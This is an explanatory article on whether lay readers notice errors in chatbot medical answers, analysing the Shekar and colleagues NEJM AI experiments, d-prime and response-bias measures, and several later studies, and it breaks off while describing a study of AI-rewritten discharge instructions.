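# Lay Readers and Errors in AI-Generated Medical Answers

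## What does it mean for a lay reader to detect an error in a medical answer?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT now answer medical questions for the general public. They run on large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on text to generate text. Some of their answers are wrong, and since 2023 researchers have tested whether lay readers, meaning people without medical training who read or rate a medical answer, notice the errors. The results matter for patient safety. They also matter for how LLMs are built, because companies use people's ratings of answers to compare and train them.

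Many Americans get medical answers from chatbots. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, found that 34% use chatbots for at least one health purpose. A quarter of adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Only 5% of the users called the information unhelpful. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* examined 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that Americans shared with researchers and found that about one in ten was mainly about health, the largest share of any of the 28 subjects.

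One question from the experiments in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) shows the reader's difficulty. Someone on HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public, asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix their subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin, usually after a lung has collapsed. The doctor answered no. Doctors treat the condition by draining the air from around the lung with a tube, and lung reduction surgery is an elective operation with a different purpose. GPT-3, an early LLM from OpenAI, answered that the surgery might improve the condition but that this was not guaranteed. The paper includes both answers among its example materials but doesn't give its physicians' verdict on GPT-3's, so calling that answer wrong relies on the doctor's explanation.

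A reader without training can see that both answers address the question and that neither contradicts itself. The AI answer also sounds careful, since it promises nothing. But the reader cannot tell from the page whether the operation has anything to do with the condition. The word "emphysema" makes this harder, because surgeons do perform lung reduction surgery for the lung disease of that name, but not for air under the skin. Looking up both terms would probably settle the matter, but the reader would need a reason to do so. Outside an experiment, the reader usually sees only one answer, without a doctor's "no" beside it to raise doubt.

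### Four outcomes

"Detecting the error" could mean several things in this example, and studies often conflate them. The reader might guess that a machine wrote the sentence about surgery, or judge that the sentence is false. They might also report how much they trust it, or take some action, such as asking a surgeon for the operation.

Source identification, or judging whether a doctor or an AI wrote an answer, is a poor measure of error detection. Doctors and AI systems both write right and wrong answers, so a reader could identify every AI answer without knowing which of them are wrong.

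Judging whether an answer is correct comes closest to the everyday sense of detecting an error. Shekar and colleagues asked participants whether each answer was valid, yes or no. They measured trust separately, on a scale from 1 to 5, and a reader can give a middling trust score without deciding whether the answer is correct. Surveys often measure something even further from detection, such as people's confidence in their own judgment. In a 2024 poll by KFF, a US health policy organisation, 56% of adults were not confident that they could tell true from false in what chatbots told them, but this doesn't show how often people accept a wrong answer.

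Readers' actions can differ from their beliefs about an answer. Someone might believe the answer about surgery and still ring a doctor, or doubt it but have no doctor to ring. Researchers use the word overreliance for accepting or acting on AI advice that is wrong, but few can observe people acting on it. Shekar and colleagues asked participants to imagine being the patient and to rate how likely they would be to follow the advice and to seek medical attention.

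### Kinds of error

The answer about lung surgery contains a false statement. A reader needs medical knowledge, or a second source, to catch one.

Omissions are harder to detect because the reader has to notice something that isn't on the page. An answer may name a correct treatment but leave out the alternatives, or the symptom that should send the patient to hospital. Shekar and colleagues had their physicians rate completeness separately from accuracy so they could mark an answer as accurate but incomplete.

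An answer can also name the right illness but get the urgency wrong, and so give the wrong disposition, which is the decision about where to seek care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Riddle (2026), in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, described a study in which researchers gave ChatGPT a range of medical scenarios. It treated 52% of the emergency cases as less serious than they were, including a patient with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, who was close to respiratory failure. It handled textbook emergencies correctly. An OpenAI spokesperson objected that the study did not represent how people use ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), a later model is better at recognising when someone may need urgent care, so the 52% should not be read as a rate for current systems.

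LLMs also invent details, such as a clinical trial that never took place or a dose with no basis. Researchers call this hallucination. A lay reader can catch a made-up reference by searching for it and finding nothing, but a made-up dose is harder to catch because it looks like any other dose.

Some errors arise as much from the question as from the answer. Andrew Bean, a researcher at Oxford University, described to Riddle two people who consulted an AI about the same life-threatening scenario. One typed that it was the worst headache they had ever had, and the AI sent them to the emergency room. The other did not describe it that way, and the AI told them to take aspirin and stay at home. A physician who saw only the second person's words might have found that advice reasonable, even though it was wrong for that patient.

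### Who decides that an answer is wrong

Researchers score a lay reader's judgment of an answer against an accuracy label, which usually comes from physicians. In the study by Shekar and colleagues, four physicians rated each of 150 AI answers for accuracy with a Yes (3 points), a Maybe (2) or a No (1). Answers with 10 or more points in total counted as high accuracy and the rest as low accuracy, which put 44% of the answers in the low group.

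Under this cut-off, an answer could count as low accuracy even though no physician had called it wrong, because one Yes and three Maybes make 9 points. If a lay reader who accepts such an answer has made a mistake at all, it is much smaller than accepting an answer that all four physicians rejected.

The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers they rated. In a side experiment, physicians who knew the sources rated the AI answers below the doctors' answers for accuracy, while six others who did not know found no significant difference. Different people did the two sets of ratings, so differences between the raters may explain some of the gap. Still, the result suggests that the labels somewhat understated the AI's accuracy.

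Physicians also disagree with one another. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements from a dataset in which physicians graded AI health answers against written criteria. Two physicians usually graded each case, and the graders split in 22.5% of cases. Differences between individual physicians, such as how strictly they graded, accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in grades. The graders agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and split over borderline ones, though this pattern partly results from how Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality, which they estimated from the same grades. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds of a split, while real uncertainty in medical knowledge made no difference. On criteria about emergency referrals, where errors of urgency would appear, the graders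 split in 25.8% of cases.

Physicians also disagree when no AI is involved. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of pathologists reading breast biopsies, in which agreement was 75.3% overall and 48% for borderline abnormalities. When physicians disagree about an answer, a lay reader's acceptance of it is little evidence that they missed an error, so the fairest test of lay readers uses answers whose errors physicians agree on.

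### Discrimination and response bias

Suppose a study shows a reader a mix of correct and wrong answers and asks whether each one is right. The reader accepts 80% of the correct answers and 60% of the wrong ones. This reader would look gullible to someone who saw only the 60% figure and competent to someone who saw only the 80% figure.

Discrimination is how far a reader's acceptance of correct answers exceeds their acceptance of wrong ones. Response bias is the reader's general readiness to accept answers, right or wrong. The usual measure of discrimination is d-prime:

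d-prime = z(0.80) − z(0.60) = 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so z(0.50) is zero. The formula comes from a simple model of the reader. Each answer gives the reader an impression of correctness, which is stronger on average for correct answers, and the reader accepts every answer whose impression passes a personal threshold. If the impressions from correct and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width, d-prime is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. A d-prime of zero means that the reader cannot tell correct answers from wrong ones. With a d-prime of 0.59, a reader shown one correct and one wrong answer would find the correct one more convincing about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

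Response bias is the position of the threshold. A common measure is c, which is minus the average of the two z values. This reader's c is about −0.55, and the negative value means the reader leans towards accepting answers.

| Reader | Accepts of correct answers | Accepts of wrong answers | d-prime | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worked case | 80% | 60% | 0.59 | −0.55 |
| Equally discerning, more sceptical | 40% | 20% | 0.59 | +0.55 |
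| Trusts nearly everything | 95% | 95% | 0 | −1.64 |
| Doubts nearly everything | 5% | 5% | 0 | +1.64 |

A reader who accepts 95% of answers, right or wrong, and a reader who rejects 95% of them both have a d-prime of zero, because neither one's verdict depends on whether the answer is right. (For a reader who accepts every answer, z is infinite, so researchers adjust the rates slightly before calculating d-prime.) If researchers count only how many wrong answers people accept, the reader who rejects nearly everything will look like an excellent judge.

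The percentage of correct verdicts can also mislead, because it depends on the mix of answers. If nine answers in ten are correct, the reader in the worked case gives the right verdict 76% of the time. The reader who trusts nearly everything is right 86% of the time, despite being unable to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

Errors in the accuracy labels also distort d-prime, usually by lowering it. Suppose a fifth of the answers that physicians labelled wrong were actually correct, and the reader in the worked case accepted 80% of those. The reader's apparent rate of accepting wrong answers would rise from 60% to 64%, and d-prime would fall from 0.59 to 0.48, even though the reader's ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones had not changed.

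### Where the question came from

Early studies of chatbot medical advice did not measure whether lay readers could detect errors. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) took 195 questions from a Reddit forum where verified physicians answer the public and put them to ChatGPT in December 2022. Licensed health professionals then compared the physician's answer to each question with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which. They preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of 585 evaluations.

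That result drew attention to chatbots as a source of medical advice, but it has weaknesses. The evaluators also co-wrote the paper. ChatGPT's answers averaged 211 words against the physicians' 52, and when Ayers and colleagues looked only at the longest quarter of the physicians' answers, the preference for the chatbot fell to 62%. The evaluators did not rate accuracy or invented information separately from overall quality. Most importantly here, no patients or other lay people rated the answers. The evaluators were health professionals, who have at least some means of noticing that an answer is wrong.

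Nov, Singh and Mann (2023), in *Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, asked lay people who had written each answer. They took ten patient questions from health records, each with a reply from a human provider and one from ChatGPT of about the same length. The 392 participants whose responses they analysed saw one reply to each question, knew that five of the ten came from a chatbot, and could earn a bonus for identifying the sources. Participants recognised 65.5% of the chatbot replies and 65.1% of the human ones. The d-prime formula also applies here, with "a chatbot wrote this" in place of "this is right", and the pooled figures give a d-prime of about 0.79, with almost no bias towards either source.

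That number measures only how well participants identified the source. Nov and colleagues deliberately did not evaluate the accuracy of the replies, so the study could not measure whether participants spotted mistakes. It did ask how much they trusted chatbots in general, though not how much they trusted the replies they had just read. Trust averaged 3.94 out of 5 for logistical matters such as scheduling and 2.89 for treatment advice. It did not differ significantly between people who were good at identifying the source and people who were bad at it, which fits Nov and colleagues' description of the two as "separate questions".

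Testing whether lay readers detect errors requires showing them answers of known accuracy. Shekar and colleagues did this in a 2025 *NEJM AI* study, and their participants trusted low-accuracy AI answers about as much as doctors' answers.

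## What did the 2025 NEJM AI experiment find?

The study by Shekar and colleagues consists of three online experiments with about 100 people each and a smaller one with physicians. The 2024 preprint has a supplement with the full statistics, and *NEJM AI* published the article in 2025 under a new title. According to the preprint's title, people view AI answers as being "as valid as doctors", and according to its abstract, low-accuracy answers perform much like doctors' answers, "if not more". The published abstract, reproduced in MIT Media Lab's *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, omits both phrases but still includes the claim that low-accuracy answers "performed very similarly to doctors' responses".

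### The answers and their grades

The 150 HealthTap questions covered six areas of medicine, 25 in each, and a doctor had already answered every one on the site. Shekar and colleagues put the same questions to text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, with its default settings. Four general physicians from Stanford University and the University of California, San Francisco, then graded its answers.

The grading instructions defined Yes as an answer that was entirely accurate and up to date, No as one that included something inaccurate, and Maybe as one with information that was open to debate or depended heavily on the situation. An answer could therefore be in the low-accuracy group without containing any false statements.

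The cut-off of 10 points put 84 answers in the high-accuracy group and 66 in the low-accuracy group. The preprint contains two conflicting versions of this rule. In the main text, an answer with even one No cannot count as high accuracy. But three Yeses and a No also add up to 10 points, so under the points version an answer could count as high accuracy even if one physician had found an error in it.

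For the experiments with lay readers, Shekar and colleagues picked 30 answers from each group and added 30 of the doctors' answers. The preprint gives no rule for choosing the 30 low-accuracy answers out of 66, so the set could lean towards obvious errors or borderline cases. Nobody sorted the doctors' answers by accuracy beforehand, so they served as the standard of comparison regardless of their quality.

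The participants came from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit people for online studies. Each participant rated ten answers drawn at random from the 90, so about ten people judged each answer. The statistical analysis accounted for participants who rate everything generously and answers that convince nearly everyone.

### Experiment 1: guessing the source

In the first experiment, 98 participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right for 50% of the doctors' answers, 53% of the high-accuracy AI answers and 50% of the low-accuracy ones. These rates give a d-prime of about 0.04, close to the zero expected from random guessing.

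They were also about as confident when wrong as when right. On a scale from 1 to 5, their mean confidence in correct and incorrect guesses was 3.94 and 3.98 for doctors' answers, 3.78 and 3.77 for high-accuracy AI answers, and 3.94 and 4.02 for low-accuracy ones. (The preprint's main text misprints two of these figures, but its supplement has them right.)

In a study by Nov and colleagues, participants, who could earn a bonus for good guesses, identified about 65% of sources correctly. Shekar and colleagues' conclusion that the general public cannot tell AI answers from doctors' answers is therefore too broad. The two studies also used replies from different models and different doctors, and how well people identify the source probably depends a good deal on such details.

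Participants recognised low-accuracy AI answers as AI no more often than accurate ones, so mistakes did not help them identify the source. They may still have doubted wrong answers that they attributed to a doctor, but the first experiment included no question about that.

### Experiment 2: judging the answers

In the second experiment, 96 other participants judged the answers without being told who had written them. The validity row below gives the share who answered yes to "Is this a valid response?", and the other rows give mean ratings on a scale of 1 to 5.

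| Question | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid? | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Trustworthy? | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory? | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Do you understand the answer? | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Would you follow the advice? | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would you search for more information? | 3.94 | 3.65 | 3.88 |
| Would you seek medical attention? | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

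High-accuracy AI answers scored significantly higher than doctors' answers on validity, trust and completeness (p = 0.011, 0.005 and 0.004). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if no real difference existed, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Low-accuracy AI answers scored slightly higher than doctors' answers on the same three questions, but not significantly (p = 0.28, 0.16 and 0.18).

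The comparison between high-accuracy and low-accuracy AI answers bears most directly on error detection, and its differences were also not significant (p = 0.12, 0.16 and 0.18). Hedrih (2025), in *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice*, incorrectly reported that participants rated high-accuracy answers significantly above both other types. The mistake is easy to make because the published abstract describes those answers as "significantly more valid" without specifying that the comparison was with doctors' answers.

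Participants' willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly among the three types of answer (p = 0.094), and Shekar and colleagues describe it as relatively equal. The wording of the survey question weakens this result, because it first told participants to imagine asking *their doctor* the medical question. The 3.85 rating for low-accuracy answers therefore applies to advice that participants had pictured as coming from their own physician. They might well respond differently to the same advice from a chatbot.

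Both abstracts also go beyond the measurements when they state that participants tend to follow "potentially harmful medical advice" and seek "unnecessary medical attention". The physicians graded how accurate, complete and definite the answers were, but not whether they were harmful or whether the person asking needed to see a doctor. Going to a clinic after receiving a doubtful answer may be sensible.

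### Experiment 3: changing the label

The third experiment repeated the second with 100 new participants, but the survey began by telling each participant that all the answers came from a doctor, from an AI, or from a doctor assisted by an AI. The researchers assigned these labels at random, regardless of who had written the answers. Participants rated how much they trusted the answers.

| Actual source | Labelled "Doctor" | Labelled "AI" | Labelled "Doctor assisted by AI" |
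|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' answers | 4.15 | 3.87 | 3.75 |
| High-accuracy AI | 4.55 | 4.10 | 4.10 |
| Low-accuracy AI | 4.09 | 3.93 | 4.01 |

The label made little difference to most ratings, but participants trusted high-accuracy AI answers almost half a point more when they believed a doctor had written them. They also trusted doctors' answers more under the "Doctor" label than under the "Doctor assisted by AI" label, which earned no more trust than the "AI" label. Shekar and colleagues note that this is hard to reconcile with their own recommendation that doctors and AI systems work together.

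The label had no significant effect on trust in low-accuracy answers (p = 0.49). Shekar and colleagues suggest that a trusted source and an accurate answer reinforce each other. If so, participants could to some extent tell which answers were accurate, because otherwise the label could not have raised trust in those answers alone. With the "Doctor" label, the gap in trust between high-accuracy and low-accuracy answers was 0.46 points, more than twice the gap in the second experiment.

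The evidence for this is weak, however. The researchers tested the label's effect separately within each type of answer but did not test whether the effect differed between types. They also ran 24 such tests (eight questions for each of three types of answer), and about one in twenty tests will come out significant by chance alone.

### The physicians' blind grades

In the side experiment, Shekar and colleagues had three of the original four physicians, who knew whether each answer came from a doctor or AI, grade the doctors' answers as well. Six new physicians graded both kinds of answer without knowing the source. Each answer received three grades in each round, for a maximum total of 9.

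| Mean score out of 9 | Doctors' answers | AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, source hidden | 8.24 | 8.11 |
| Accuracy, source known | 8.12 | 7.00 |
| Completeness, source hidden | 7.43 | 7.23 |
| Completeness, source known | 7.29 | 6.29 |

The physicians who knew the source of each answer gave the doctors' answers almost the same accuracy score as the blind physicians did, so they were not simply stricter graders. But they scored the AI answers more than a point lower. Shekar and colleagues call this a bias against AI. Another possible explanation is that physicians who knew an answer came from AI checked it more carefully and found real errors that the blind physicians missed. The experiment does not show which explanation is correct. If it is the second, even physicians miss errors when they have no reason to be suspicious.

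Blind grading would have labeled far fewer AI answers as low accuracy. With three graders, the study counted a score of 6 or less as low accuracy. The blind scores for AI answers had a mean of 8.11 and a standard deviation of 0.96. By Cantelli's inequality, which limits how much of any distribution can lie far to one side of its mean, at most about 17% of those scores could be 6 or below. Blind grading would therefore have put no more than about 25 of the 150 AI answers in the low-accuracy group, compared with 66 under the original grading.

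Shekar and colleagues acknowledge that the experts who set the standard of truth have their own biases, but keep the original labels. They also list the small number of physicians as a limitation, but say it is not critical because they ultimately reduced the scores to two categories. This doesn't help with borderline answers, because using two categories puts an answer with a plain error in the same group as one that three physicians found debatable.

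The blind grades also contradict the claim in both abstracts that experts as well as lay people found AI answers "more thorough and accurate" than doctors' answers. The physicians graded AI answers lower than doctors' answers on accuracy and completeness in both rounds, and only the lay participants preferred the AI answers.

### The doctors' answers as a yardstick

The study's headline result compared AI answers with doctors' answers, so interpreting it requires knowing what the doctors wrote. In one of the preprint's examples, a person had had headaches since a brain injury four years earlier. They suspected occipital neuralgia, a stabbing nerve pain at the back of the head, and asked how to diagnose it. The doctor copied the question, added the person's age and sex, and advised seeing a primary care physician or a paediatric neurologist soon. GPT-3's answer was that no single test is definitive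 and that doctors combine the patient's history and a physical exam with tests such as scans and nerve conduction studies.

GPT-3's reply leaves something out. The international diagnostic criteria, as quoted in *Refractory occipital neuralgia treatment with nerve decompression surgery*, include relief of the pain after a nerve block, an injection that numbs the nerve. According to *The Potential Roles of Cervical Plexus Abnormalities in Occipital Neuralgia*, such a block is the most commonly used tool for diagnosing the condition. A lay reader has no way of noticing that it is missing. Yet GPT-3 did answer the question, and the doctor didn't. (The preprint does not give the physicians' grade for this answer.)

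A participant could reasonably call GPT-3's reply valid and the doctor's invalid. "Is this a valid response?" can mean "Is this true?" or "Is this a proper answer to what the person asked?", and the doctor's reply is invalid only in the second sense. This ambiguity may partly explain the 19% of verdicts that went against doctors' answers.

Another example came from an American football player who wanted to tape his hands to prevent injuries. The doctor's reply was knowledgeable but full of typing errors and half-finished sentences. It warned that tape can roll up into a tight ring and cut off the circulation. GPT-3's reply was cleanly written and suggested taping the palms, and taping the fingers together so that they cannot move independently, but it left out the warning about circulation. Readers who rated the two replies by how well they read would prefer the one without the safety information.

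HealthTap's format encouraged short replies. In InformationWeek's *Ask A Doctor*, an early report on the site, HealthTap's chief executive said that doctors had 400 characters for an answer and that patients would have to visit a physician to learn more. The limit cannot have applied to every reply, since the one about taping is longer. But the doctor's answer about lung reduction surgery is almost exactly 400 characters long and shortens "subcutaneous" to "Subcut." to fit. In a reply on the site, HealthTap (2019) still warned that "room for a response is limited" and described the doctors as volunteers. Hedrih makes the same point about the comparison, noting that volunteers on a forum aim to be useful and may not give the best or most thorough replies they could.

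The lung surgery example also shows that a short reply can be good. The doctor described a drainage tube, which is the standard treatment, according to *Treatment of Severe Subcutaneous Emphysema With a Negative Pressure Wound Therapy Dressing*. GPT-3's suggestion that surgery might help looks worse, because air under the skin is a common complication of chest surgery, especially in patients with severe emphysema, according to *A Case of Tension Subcutaneous Emphysema Treated With Minimally Invasive Open-Window Thoracostomy*.

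Shekar and colleagues checked whether differences in language could explain the ratings. The three types of answer did not differ significantly in length (47 words on average for doctors, 44 for high-accuracy AI and 40 for low-accuracy AI), in emotional tone, or on the Flesch Reading Ease scale. They conclude that they had controlled for language. But the Flesch formula uses only sentence length and syllables per word, so it cannot detect a garbled sentence. In both of the first two experiments, participants understood the AI answers significantly better than the doctors', and in the second the gap between high-accuracy AI and doctors was wider on understanding than on trust. Some of the AI's advantage in trust may therefore come from clearer writing.

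### An old model and imagined patients

OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 4 January 2024 as the shutdown date for text-davinci-002, the model used in the study, so nobody could consult it by the time *NEJM AI* published the results. The share of answers in the low-accuracy group, 44%, therefore does not measure how often current chatbots are wrong.

Shekar and colleagues expect their findings on lay readers to apply to newer models. They argue that these models share GPT-3's basic design and training methods and can still invent things, so the problem will persist and may even grow. They add that it is worrying if even an old model's poor answers convinced people. The first argument shows that newer models still make errors, but not whether readers notice them. Current chatbots write much longer answers than GPT-3's 40-odd words, which gives readers more to check but also more to be impressed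 by, so it is hard to guess whether they would notice errors more or less often. Later experiments on discrimination used newer models and are better evidence on this point.

The participants also had to imagine being patients, based on a stranger's question. Shekar and colleagues concede that this removes a patient's emotional stake and knowledge of their own condition. That knowledge could help patients spot errors. Someone who has had headaches for four years may know that a doctor once numbed the nerve, and may wonder why the answer does not mention it. But a frightened patient might accept reassurance that a detached reader would question.

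Shekar and colleagues also acknowledge that their sample skewed towards people who were comfortable with technology and people under 50. Only one of the 96 participants in the second experiment was 65 or older. Each participant judged ten cases, each consisting of a single question and answer, with no chance to ask for more. They point out that a doctor in a clinic would normally ask for context before giving advice. A patient using a chatbot can also question a doubtful point or repeat a question, which might expose an error or only produce a more persuasive version of it.

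### How similar is "very similarly"?

A non-significant difference is weak evidence that two ratings are equal, because a small or noisy experiment can miss a real difference. Shekar and colleagues tested only for differences. To show that the ratings were equivalent, they would have had to decide in advance how large a gap would matter and then test whether the true gap was smaller.

The reported means and p-values allow a rough estimate of how large a difference the second experiment could have missed. Readers rated low-accuracy AI answers 0.20 points lower on trust than high-accuracy ones. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about zero to nearly half a point. The result is therefore compatible with readers ignoring accuracy altogether, but also with readers trusting less accurate answers noticeably less. For validity,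 the p-value of 0.12 includes a correction for making three comparisons, and without it would be about 0.06.

The point estimates favour some ability to discriminate. Participants called 95% of high-accuracy and 87% of low-accuracy AI answers valid:

d-prime = z(0.95) − z(0.87) = 1.64 − 1.13 = 0.52 (after rounding)

That d-prime is close to the 0.59 of the reader in the earlier worked case, but the response bias is much stronger. For Shekar and colleagues' participants, c is about −1.39, compared with −0.55 for that reader. They accepted nearly every answer, which left little room to show how well they could tell the answers apart. With rates this close to 100%, small changes in them also change d-prime a lot. If participants had accepted 93% of the high-accuracy answers instead of 95%, d-prime would fall to 0.35.

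The third experiment produced almost the same result with different participants. Averaged over the three labels, they called about 95% of high-accuracy answers and 88% of low-accuracy answers valid, and gave them average trust ratings of 4.25 and 4.01, respectively. Seeing this gap in two samples makes chance a less likely explanation. But both groups rated answers from the same collection, and because GPT-3 answered each question only once, the high-accuracy and low-accuracy answers were to different questions. Differences between the questions, rather than the accuracy of the answers, could have produced the gap both times.

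Borderline answers may also have hidden some of the readers' ability to detect wrong answers. Suppose half of the low-accuracy answers were merely debatable, and participants accepted these as often as the high-accuracy ones. Given the 87% acceptance rate for all low-accuracy answers, participants would then have accepted 79% of the answers that were really wrong. That is still a large majority, and d-prime for those answers would be about 0.84. The true share of debatable answers in the set of 30 is unknown, so this example shows only how much the labels could matter.

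The evidence is stronger for the comparison with doctors. Low-accuracy answers from GPT-3 scored 0.21 points higher on trust than answers volunteer doctors had written on a forum, with a confidence interval from slightly below zero to nearly half a point. Readers may have trusted the low-accuracy answers more than the doctors' or about equally, but the interval rules out that they trusted them much less. Results were similar in the third experiment, where average trust was 4.01 for low-accuracy AI answers and 3.92 for doctors' answers.

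## How well do lay readers separate right from wrong answers in later experiments?

In later experiments, lay readers usually rated right answers above wrong ones, but the gap varied widely. In one survey, readers accepted three quarters of the correct answers and fewer than a quarter of the wrong ones. In another experiment, more than 5,000 people rated wrong answers almost as accurate as right ones. Much of this variation probably arises because researchers write or choose the wrong answers, and some are far easier to doubt than others.

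### Advice that sounds wrong, and advice that sounds right

Readers did best in a survey from August 2025. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people, most of them in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, 15 short exchanges with a chatbot. Each of five problems had three exchanges, two with accurate answers and one with an inaccurate answer. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the advice was accurate, whether the chatbot sounded confident, whether they would follow the advice and whether they would seek a second opinion. The table gives the share who at least somewhat agreed that the advice was accurate.

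| Problem | The two accurate answers | The inaccurate answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 79% and 87% | 27% |
| Rash | 65% and 86% | 22% |
| Headache with visual disturbance | 80% and 70% | 36% |
| Heartburn | 73% and 76% | 11% |
| Child with high fever | 75% and 62% | 17% |

On average, 75% of readers agreed with accurate advice and 23% agreed with inaccurate advice. About 19% were neutral about the inaccurate advice, so only 58% rejected it.

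Participants in Denecke and Gabarron's study were best at rejecting the wrong answer about heartburn and much worse with chest pain. This doesn't fit well with the researchers' suggestion that people spot false reassurance more easily when they know a condition is dangerous, as with chest pain, than with rashes or heartburn. The wording may matter more than the danger. The heartburn answer told the user to ignore the problem because heartburn is "never dangerous", a claim sweeping enough to raise doubt. The headache answer, which misled the most people, attributed the symptoms to eye strain or dehydration and suggested rest and water. This is ordinary advice for a headache, but it is flawed because of what it leaves out.

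Several features of the survey probably made errors easier to detect than they would be in everyday use. The exchanges came from an AI tool prompted to write both accurate and inaccurate versions, so the errors were deliberate. Everyone also saw the exchanges in the same order. If that order followed their numbering, each wrong answer came between the two right answers to the same problem. In that case, a participant would have read that chest pain could be a heart attack and required an ambulance, then seen the inaccurate advice about chest pain on the next page. Participants could also go back and change their ratings.

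The accuracy labels are less reliable than those in the study by Shekar and colleagues, because Denecke and Gabarron decided themselves which answers were accurate, without consulting a clinician or clinical guidelines. Some of the 30% who disagreed with one "accurate" answer about a feverish child may have had good reason to. Denecke and Gabarron also didn't ask participants about their education or profession, so some may have had medical training.

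Denecke and Gabarron also varied the chatbot's tone, and conclude that participants heard it as confident whether its wording was confident or tentative. Their means suggest that participants heard more confidence in accurate answers than in inaccurate ones. Accurate answers averaged 5.4 out of 7 for perceived confidence when worded confidently and 5.3 when worded tentatively. Inaccurate answers averaged about 4, again with little difference between the two tones. When people rated how confident the chatbot sounded, they may have been rating how convincing they found the advice.

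Participants were also more willing to follow the two tentative pieces of wrong advice (3.7 and 3.8) than the three confident ones (2.4 to 2.9). The confident tone may have put people off, but the five answers concerned five different problems, so their content could equally explain the difference.

With a disclaimer, between 50% and 89% of participants said they would seek a second opinion, depending on the scenario. Without one, the figure reached about 88%. (The article gives 41% as the lowest figure without a disclaimer, but the maximums it gives for neutral and negative replies imply at least 63%.) These results are hard to interpret because the advice also differed between answers with and without disclaimers, and one disclaimer came with an instruction to call emergency services. Only one of the five wrong answers had a disclaimer, so the survey can't show whether disclaimers help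 people notice errors.

Wrong advice can also sound right because people have heard it from their own doctors. For *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026) asked 100 adults in Bangalore in 2024 which of two chatbots' advice they would accept. Both made the same correct diagnosis, but one then followed clinical guidelines while the other prescribed treatments that Indian doctors often give against those guidelines: antibiotics for a cold, an antidiarrhoeal drug for a toddler and an injection for a tension headache.

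Fifty-four percent of participants chose the overprescribing chatbot in at least two of the three comparisons. That share does not differ significantly from half, although Raghunath and colleagues describe it as a majority rejecting guideline-based advice. Participants as a group showed no preference for the better treatment. Only two of the 100 explained their choice by saying that antibiotics are inappropriate for viral infections. Others argued that advice to rest was not a treatment, or that their own doctor always gave antibiotics for a fever. The question was about acceptance, so a participant could have known the guideline and still preferred the pills.

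### The same false claims in different formats

In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026) tested whether the format of a claim affects how well people judge it. They used four claims that a fact-checking service had assessed. The two true claims were that soaking the feet in warm water can help reduce a fever and that vitamin C supplements do not prevent infections. The two false claims were that drinking one's own urine is a treatment and that 80% of people with high blood pressure need no medication.

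Each of 405 Polish participants read all four texts in the same format (an online article, a conversation with ChatGPT or a discussion forum post). They rated the credibility of each text from 1 to 5.

| Format | True texts | False texts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 0.99 |
| LLM conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 |
| Discussion forum | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 |

The format did not significantly change how true texts scored. False texts scored 0.38 points higher as an LLM conversation than as an article, and 0.66 points higher as a forum post. Readers of the LLM conversation therefore separated true from false about half as well as readers of the article did.

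Even so, the false texts scored below the midpoint of the scale in every format, so the average reader leaned towards disbelieving them. The true texts scored only just above the midpoint. Readers seem to have been wary of everything they read, unlike the participants in Shekar and colleagues' study, who accepted nearly every answer.

It is not clear which part of the format was responsible. The article had a photograph and sharing buttons, and the forum post came from a username that suggested health expertise. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero propose that conversation makes people less vigilant, and the forum result fits that idea. But the suggested expertise alone could have raised trust, regardless of the conversational layout.

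They also excluded 49 people who misidentified the format after reading the texts. This makes the groups slightly less comparable than random assignment would have, because the people excluded may differ from one format to another. The sample was 80% female and mostly students.

The choice of claims further limits the result. Only two were false, and both were existing health myths, not mistakes made by an LLM. One of the true claims is also uncertain, since Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero acknowledge that the evidence for warm foot baths is limited.

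### Errors with the original text alongside

Readers don't need medical knowledge to find an error if they have a reliable text to compare with. In *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026) gave participants such a text, using five sets of real hospital discharge instructions. Each participant saw one original beside a version by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some versions preserved the medical content, and others contained deliberate changes to critical details.

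The first experiment had 338 students, almost all in business or economics, and the altered versions had errors in three places. The second had 563 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and its altered versions had errors in six places. Participants then rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with statements about trust.

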